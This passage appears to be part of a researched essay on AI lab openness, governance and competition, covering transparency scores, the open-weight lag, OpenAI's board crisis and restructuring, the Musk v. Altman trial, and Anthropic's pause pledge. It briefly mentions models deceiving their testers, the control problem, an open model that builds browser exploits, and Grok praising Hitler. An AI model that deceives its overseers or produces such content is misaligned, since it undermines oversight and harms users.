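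*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Part of the fall from 58 to 41 therefore reflects a harder test, though some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the compute and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

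Comparisons between companies are more reliable, because all of them faced the same new questions. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025. The new questions may have suited the other four better, but that is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Anthropic disclosed enough to earn every point that OpenAI did, except on rewards for people who report flaws and the policy on keeping users' data, and it also earned points that OpenAI did not.

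Companies that release weights can still be secretive about their research. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues classed as developers of open models, averaged 30 points, while IBM, which also releases weights, scored 95. Companies were generally most secretive about training data, compute and how people use their models. Wan and colleagues expect market forces to do little to increase disclosure on many of these subjects, and suggest considering regulation.

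### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier, and the best model overall was 8 points ahead on the index.

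The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, both of which would make the true lag longer.

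Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports that the lag on the same index has stayed roughly between three and seven months since DeepSeek's R1 model. But it notes that simple, standardised tests do not use the coding tools that companies train their models to work with. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

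These figures are encouraging for anyone who shares the founders' aim of spreading AI widely. A person who downloads a model gets roughly what the leading companies were selling a few months before, though running it still takes expensive hardware. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, not from OpenAI. The short gap also limits what a company can achieve by withholding weights for safety. Doing so may give the public a few months to prepare, but other companies may then release something similar.

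Misuse is less speculative now than it was with GPT-2. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. This strengthens the case for withholding the weights of such models more than the case for withholding a model's size or the amount of compute used to train it.

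### What a count of papers leaves out

Paper counts are a simpler measure of openness, but they mostly show who does the research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in the journal Science in 2023 that companies had co-authored 38 per cent of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2020, up from 22 per cent in 2000. Companies also built 96 per cent of the largest models in 2021. DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha cited in Sifted, a news site about European start-ups.

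A laboratory can keep figures like these high while sharing much less. DeepMind could publish as many papers as before under a six-month embargo, but that delay is longer than the roughly four months by which open models trail the leading ones. Two students could rebuild GPT-2 from its paper, but GPT-4's technical report, which also counts as a publication, gives too little detail for anyone to do the same.

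The gap between what OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld was especially large on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had neither released nor named. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. OpenAI estimated the compute at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, but did not publish the prompts. It summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to Free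 Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Secrecy about the method does less harm in mathematics than in most sciences, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version that a computer can check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Outsiders could follow those corrections because the papers were public. Public papers can still be unreadable, however. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says that if he had received one of them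 as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

The manuscripts are also evidence about the model, but outsiders cannot check this evidence because they cannot give the model the same problems, see how much help it had or test how often it fails. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it did not disclose the architecture or the cost per problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, explains that the company tests models on open research problems while it is still developing them.

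OpenAI says it is working to release the mathematics model responsibly but has given no date. It may be holding the model back for further testing, which would be a sensible precaution with a very capable model. Publishing the results in the meantime may also help OpenAI, which plans to list its shares, as Information Age points out, because investors may take them as a sign that AGI is close.

Information Age also describes a dispute in which the missing details matter more. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The prompts and a full record of the model's work might settle the disagreement, but checking the proof cannot.

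## What happened when OpenAI's safeguards were tested

When outsiders cannot check a laboratory's work, they have to trust the people who govern it. After 2019 the board of OpenAI's non-profit governed a company with investors, employee shareholders and, later, paying customers. The board used its greatest power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days.

### The safeguards on paper

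The capped-profit company's main safeguards were control by the non-profit's board, a duty to put the Charter above profit, and limits on directors with a financial stake. Employees and investors had to sign an agreement accepting that they might lose some or all of their stakes for the sake of the mission, and OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the later restructuring, quotes the company's operating agreement, under which its duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting.

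The non-profit kept control of the for-profit company but little else. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the company, according to a January 2026 ruling by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, that denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment. Those employees could now grow rich if the company did. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the influence of ordinary shareholders but left their missions exposed to pressure from "superstakeholders", the staff and business partners with large claims on future profits.

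The profit cap also became looser than the 2019 announcement suggested. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested that year, $12 billion on the $2 billion it added in 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it added in 2023. The multiple fell from 20 to 6, as OpenAI had said it would in later rounds. But the 2023 limit was to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, and would have reached about $179 billion by January 2030, almost 18 times the investment. OpenAI's representative testified that the cap for the whole company was "north of $250 billion", and the non-profit would receive its share of the profits only after the others had received that much.

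### The dismissal of Altman

Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board during 2023, leaving six directors. Two of them, Altman and Brockman, ran the company. The other four, just enough for a majority, were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who headed the question-and-answer website Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Washington research centre.

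On 17 November the board told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him, and announced the decision within the hour. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it had lost confidence in his leadership. In about seventy pages of messages and documents compiled for the board, Sutskever and others had accused Altman of a pattern of lying to directors and senior managers, particularly about safety. When Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the dismissal, that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

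The board made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and several senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had received little warning, and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Murati tried to rehire him. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered Altman and Brockman a new research group at Microsoft. The next day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

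Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers replaced the other directors. Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release a written report, so outsiders cannot compare the firm's findings with Sutskever's evidence.

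The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, already supplied their computing power and had rights to OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with hardly any employees, while its former employees did much the same work for Microsoft, which had no charitable duty. Even directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to take Altman back.

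During the 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI, Musk told his doubtful colleagues that their freedom to resign would restrain him. The threat of resignations did prove powerful in 2023, but it restrained the board and protected the chief executive.

### Whether a better explanation would have saved the board

On one view, the board failed because it explained itself badly, and the episode is weak evidence about the influence of money. The directors gave the staff one vague sentence about candour. An internal memo added that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", which made it harder to understand why Altman had to leave so suddenly. Toner gave a fuller account only in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also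 said two executives had reported psychological abuse and supplied screenshots. If employees had heard this in November, they might have hesitated to sign the letter.

This view does not easily explain what Sutskever and Murati did. Both knew much of the evidence, because they had supplied it, yet both were working for Altman's return within days. They may have changed sides only because their uninformed colleagues were about to leave and the company was collapsing. If so, the lack of explanation was still the original cause, but good reasons were not enough to keep two of the best-informed people from changing sides once the company was in danger.

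Employees also had money at stake, because Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The letter does not show whether an employee signed out of loyalty, confusion, fear for a colleague's job or a wish to protect their wealth.

Poor communication probably explains why so many employees sided with Altman so quickly, and the commercial arrangements explain why the board had no time to win them back. A non-profit laboratory funded by donations could also have suffered a mass resignation, but its staff would not have been days away from selling shares, and no investor would have been ready to take them in with the technology and computers to continue their work. The dismissal tested whether the board could remove a chief executive it did not trust, but it did not directly test whether the board could stop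 a dangerous or profitable release, because the directors did not give such a release as their reason.

### From the December 2024 plan to the 2025 conversion

Altman had wanted to change OpenAI's structure well before the board dismissed him in 2023. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, he shared plans with Microsoft to reorganise OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort", according to the ruling on FindLaw. One aim was to end the non-profit's formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk", the legal risk that a charity serves private interests. The 2023 crisis gave investors another reason to support the change.

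In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business and that the non-profit hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. This would have left the non-profit well funded, but *Not For Private Gain* objected that the non-profit would have had no more say over the company than any minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that investors wanted conventional shares in return for the amount of capital it now needed.

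Former employees were among the strongest opponents. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to be heard in Musk's case. They wrote in their brief that OpenAI had told staff the non-profit's control was critical to its mission and had used the structure to recruit. They also accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company. They were describing promises made to them personally, though some had left for competitors and some may have held grudges. People who had accepted lower pay than Google offered because OpenAI was a non-profit had a complaint separate from Musk's.

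OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that the for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but that the non-profit would control it and be a large shareholder. It attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that Altman was only partway to separating the company from the non-profit. OpenAI was also under pressure in court. In March, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to block the conversion immediately, but according to Fortune (2025) she strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block it if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

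When the conversion closed on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Later share sales have changed those proportions. If the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 all bought new shares, and the $852 billion valuation included that money, the round reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22 per cent and Microsoft's to about 23 per cent. These estimates leave out any other shares issued since the conversion.

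The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the conversion, on conditions that included the following:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
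- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must be people who do not also sit on the company's board.

These are better terms than the December 2024 plan offered. Not For Private Gain had earlier objected that OpenAI never said the new company's directors would put the mission first, and the rule on safety and security partly answers that objection. But the rule is narrower than the old operating agreement, which gave the mission priority in everything. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The company could follow the rule on every release and still spend money opposing regulation that the Foundation's mission might favour.

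The Foundation's power to remove directors is also similar to the power that failed in 2023. Employees can still resign together, and their shares are worth more now. The committee's power over releases may be easier to use, because the committee can delay a model without removing anyone. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

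### What the non-profit gave up with the cap

The Foundation exchanged its claim on everything above the cap for ordinary shares and a right to more stock if the share price rises steeply. To simplify, suppose the company eventually pays out $852 billion, its March 2026 valuation. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake would bring it about $222 billion. Under the old rule, with a total cap of $250 billion, it would have received everything above the cap, or $602 billion. The new rule gives the Foundation more only if the total payout is below about $338 billion. At $300 billion, it would receive $78 billion instead of $50 billion.

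The actual cap was above $250 billion and growing, and a higher cap favours the new arrangement. At a payout of $852 billion, the old rule would be better for the non-profit unless the cap had passed about $630 billion. OpenAI says investors would not have put up the money to build such a valuable company on the old terms. That may be true, and a smaller share of a larger company can be worth more. But the cap existed for the case where OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is also where the non-profit gave up the most.

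### What Musk had to prove

Musk asked the court to treat his donations as a charitable trust. Under California law, he needed to show that he had intended to create a trust, that there was property in it, and that it had a charitable purpose. The dispute was mostly over purpose. A gift to a hospital for its general use creates no trust, but a gift to support medical research at the hospital can create one. OpenAI argued that Musk had simply given it money, while Musk argued that he had set two conditions: that OpenAI would stay a non-profit and that its technology would be open source.

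OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue, because he had donated through intermediaries that legally owned the money once he gave it to them. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, partly because accepting it would make a large class of charitable gifts much harder to enforce. She put his donations at about $38 million, including $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from 2016 to 2020. Musk's first complaint gave a figure of more than $44 million, and the rent does not explain the difference, because her figure already includes it.

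The judge decided only that a reasonable person could side with Musk, not that a trust existed. On a motion to end a case before trial, a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she had called the question a toss-up when she refused the injunction in 2025.

Musk's claim about openness was weaker than his claim about the non-profit, because of the certificate's loose wording and his own reply to Sutskever in January 2016. He had discussed for-profit structures himself, but to support the claim about the non-profit he could point to his September 2017 ultimatum, in which he told his colleagues to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and to Altman's warm answer.

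### Brockman's diary

The most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from private notes that Brockman had to hand over in the lawsuit. In September 2017, during the argument over control, he wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

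Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the non-profit. On 6 November, Brockman concluded from a talk with Sutskever that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight if they converted, in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". After meeting Musk that day, he added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions".

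Musk's lawyers read these notes as a plan to deceive a donor. OpenAI's complaint about missing context has some force, because the notes show a good deal of moral concern, and someone planning a theft does not usually write that it would be wrong. Brockman also seems to have been careful about what he promised. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit, but he did not guarantee it. OpenAI did not create its capped-profit company until sixteen months after these entries, by which time Musk had left.

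Brockman's notes still weaken OpenAI's claim that the cost of AGI forced it to change its structure. He believed the claim, but he was also thinking about his own fortune and about getting rid of Musk. He knew that Musk would feel misled and thought he would be right to. The notes are better evidence of Brockman's motives and views than any of the letters in the case, because in the letters he was trying to persuade somebody. But the notes record only his thoughts over a few months and cannot establish what Altman intended.

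Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had the same worry in March 2018, the year before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. When he learned of Altman's commercial plans, he wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### How much the testimony adds

Every important witness had something to gain or lose. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and Altman faced removal from OpenAI's board if he lost. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Toner and McCauley, who testified about Altman's dismissal, had lost their board seats when he returned. Zilis, who has children with Musk, had sat on OpenAI's board and carried messages between him and the company.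 Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled that her relationship with Musk was highly relevant to her credibility.

Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Under cross-examination, he complained that OpenAI's lawyer was asking questions designed to trick him. He had said in his deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", which supported OpenAI's argument that he had sued too late. When asked at the trial whether xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, he said "Partly". These admissions deserve more weight than his account of his own ideals because they hurt him.

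Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Brockman and Sutskever's September 2017 letter supports this, but in it they also questioned Altman's own wish to be chief executive. Altman applied the principle more readily to Musk than to himself. During the 2023 crisis, he insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign.

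Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, testified about winner-take-all competition between developers. His testimony is relevant to the founders' reasoning, because the race models also predict less caution when teams badly want to avoid losing. But it could not help the jury decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his money. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the court would not consider whether founding OpenAI had made AI safer.

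Cross-examination improves on interviews because a lawyer can confront a witness with what he wrote at the time. Musk has told the story of his quarrel with Page for years to people who could not do that. Cross-examination is a smaller improvement on the letters, since witnesses in 2026 had to remember conversations from 2017 and had spent months preparing with lawyers. The lawsuit contributed more through the documents it forced people to hand over than through testimony, and without it Brockman's notes and Scott's email would probably have stayed private.

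### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors first had to decide whether each claim was brought too late. They found that the claims were, and the instructions on the verdict form were then to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a trust or unjustly enriched itself. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding. She accepted it on 18 May 2026 and confirmed it in a written order two days later. DW quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

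The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk had three years to bring the first claim, for breach of trust, and sued in federal court in August 2024, so he would lose that claim if he knew or should have known about the breach before August 2021.

There was a lot of evidence that Musk should have known about the changes at OpenAI. Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft received its exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. In one message, Altman had assured him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", and the judge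 found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the profit cap or that the staff and technology had moved to the company. These omissions fairly explain why Musk did not know everything, but the jurors evidently thought he had known enough.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, as The Decoder (2026) reported. He is right that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. An appeal would be difficult, because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known is largely a question of fact. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor who says that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would have to challenge the judge's own findings.

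Musk also could not appeal at once, because a party normally has to wait until the court has decided every claim, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending in the same case. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the trust and enrichment claims alone. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The appeal that xAI filed that summer is in a different case, about trade secrets.

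The judge has appointed a mediator for all the claims without a final judgment, so the parties may settle before a higher court hears an appeal. If Musk appeals and wins on the time limit, the trust claim would most likely return to the trial court, which would then have to decide whether his donations came with conditions.

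## How later laboratories compare, and whether the race slowed

Three later laboratories provide better evidence on whether starting a more careful competitor makes AI safer, a question that neither Musk's trial nor an appeal could settle. People who had left OpenAI founded all three: Anthropic in 2021, Musk's xAI in 2023 and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founders all distrusted the existing laboratories, which by then included OpenAI, and responded by starting their own.

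### Why the Amodeis started another laboratory

Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI. He said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his colleagues left the company partly because they felt its leaders were not taking their concerns seriously.

Anthropic's first argument for building its own models was that safety researchers need them. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving the people who test it, appear only in capable models, and a method that keeps a small model under control may fail on a large one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used this point to explain why he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023. He wrote that studying the risks of that year's models was like trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

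The argument supports giving safety researchers access to capable models more strongly than it supports having them own the best one. A laboratory slightly behind the leader could study nearly all the same dangers. Outside groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, already study models they didn't build, although a company can withdraw their access at any time.

Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a careful company can improve its competitors, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and it tries to attract researchers through good practices that other companies then have to match. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies nearly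 always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei's Race to the Top differs from what Altman proposed in 2015, because Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first. Amodei writes that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his version, a careful company doesn't have to win, which was the hardest part of the counterweight argument, but it does have to be successful enough for others to copy it. Amodei admits that this creates a tension, because a leading company has more influence on the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind.

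The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to run two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. Encouraging both is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards fall well short of what superintelligence would require. And if a company can improve its rivals without leading, it is hard to justify being first as a way to improve them.

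Amodei also opposes stopping AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reason is closer to Altman's, though the rival he has in mind is chiefly China rather than Google.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic had trained an early version of its language model, Claude, by the summer of 2022. It says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and Amodei has said he did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to have the first popular chatbot, which was probably worth a great deal.

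Anthropic's delay in launching a chatbot did not prevent the race. OpenAI may have rushed out ChatGPT because it wrongly believed that Anthropic was about to launch one. If so, Anthropic's existence was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competitors' models on most common tests. In September 2026, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* described Anthropic as winning the AI race. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. One example is Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a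 result.

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would choose one director at first and a majority within about four years. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That protects the company against bad trustees, but it also lets the people with most to gain from growth remove the safeguard if enough of them agree. The trustees have appointed directors, but they have not had a public confrontation with management like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, so nobody knows who would win one. Anthropic has had stock market investors since 19 November 2026, which may increase the pressure on the trustees.

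### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the firmest safety promise any of these laboratories had made. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each one required, which it called AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to reach the next level and Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, it would pause development and deployment. The policy was meant to apply whatever other companies did.

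Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it didn't. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's main argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

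The board member was alluding to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to make him want to steer towards them. Anthropic's founders likewise knew in 2023 that they would have competitors, and a promise to pause was useful mainly because competition would one day make pausing unattractive. Critics saw the promise as the core of Anthropic's claim to be different. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, summarised it as a commitment to stop building if the company's tools outstripped its ability to control them.

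Anthropic's argument is still a serious one, because a pause might have made the world less safe if it had handed the lead to a more careless company. But every laboratory can make this argument, and a company that will be careful only when others are cannot be the first to be careful. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument about Google.

Anthropic offered more information in place of the promise. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles how a leader behaves in the race models, where a longer lead allows more caution. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, so anyone relying on it has to keep checking the current text.

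### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said the company would try to understand the universe. His safety argument was that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humans alive because they make the universe more interesting. But even if an AI found humans interesting, it might not treat them well, since scientists often dissect what interests them. Its makers would also need to know how to give it the right kind of curiosity and make that curiosity last, which is the control problem that Alexander raised in 2015.

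xAI's safeguard was its legal form. Musk set it up in Nevada as a company with a stated public benefit, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, for which the company apologised. It released its next model days later without the kind of safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish. xAI has been more open than those companies in one respect, since it has released the weights of some older models. But it has little to show for the claim that a new laboratory would be more careful than the old ones.

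Safe Superintelligence came closest to the original idea of a laboratory that did not need to sell anything. Sutskever and his co-founders announced in June 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing else first. Having no customers was also its safeguard against rushing. It nonetheless planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it raised about $3 billion in its first year.

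By late 2025 Safe Superintelligence had released no model and published almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders could not judge whether its safety work was ahead of its capabilities. One co-founder, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta. Sutskever said in an interview that November that he might change the plan and release systems gradually, since people find it hard to prepare for a technology they have never seen. That is a reasonable safety argument, but gradual release would remove the company's only distinctive safeguard.

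OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Google has invested in some of the laboratories later founded as counterweights. It owns part of Anthropic, and its parent company, Alphabet, reportedly invested in Safe Superintelligence in 2025. Neither investment gives Google control, but Google stands to profit if either company succeeds.

### Whether new laboratories hurried the others

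Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of one laboratory hurrying another. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not given the public general access to it, partly because it feared damaging its reputation. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and merged Google Brain with DeepMind that April. Microsoft had wanted to provoke Google, and Nadella told The Verge that February that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

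Google therefore released a chatbot sooner than it otherwise would have. It is harder to tell whether AI also became more capable sooner. Before ChatGPT, Google was training large models without selling them to the public, and it might have kept improving them at the same rate. But ChatGPT showed investors that people would pay for such systems, and the money that followed funded bigger models at every laboratory.

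The contest has stayed close. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. This figure measures how close the companies were, not how fast they were moving, and a small difference in test scores can count as a change of lead. But a company that expects a rival to pass it within two months has a strong reason to avoid even a short safety delay, as the race models predict.

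There is some direct evidence that competition has weakened safety rules, including Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

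### The case that the race would have come anyway

By 2023, all eight Google researchers who had published the transformer design had left the company, and several had founded AI start-ups. Any well-funded group could build on the paper, and Google could not stop its best people from leaving to do the same. So even without OpenAI, Google would probably have faced competitors by the early 2020s.

Falling costs are further evidence of this. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated in February 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $1.6 million after three years. He was explaining how DeepSeek had produced its model cheaply, and he thought the company had joined the few able to compete at the top. The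 leading companies spend what they save on larger models.

Both points are good evidence that a race was coming, but weak evidence about when it would start. Somebody still had to take the risk of training a very large transformer, and OpenAI did so with GPT-3 while others were less certain it would work. DeepSeek started after ChatGPT had shown there was a market. Even if OpenAI brought the race forward by only two or three years, safety researchers could have used that time.

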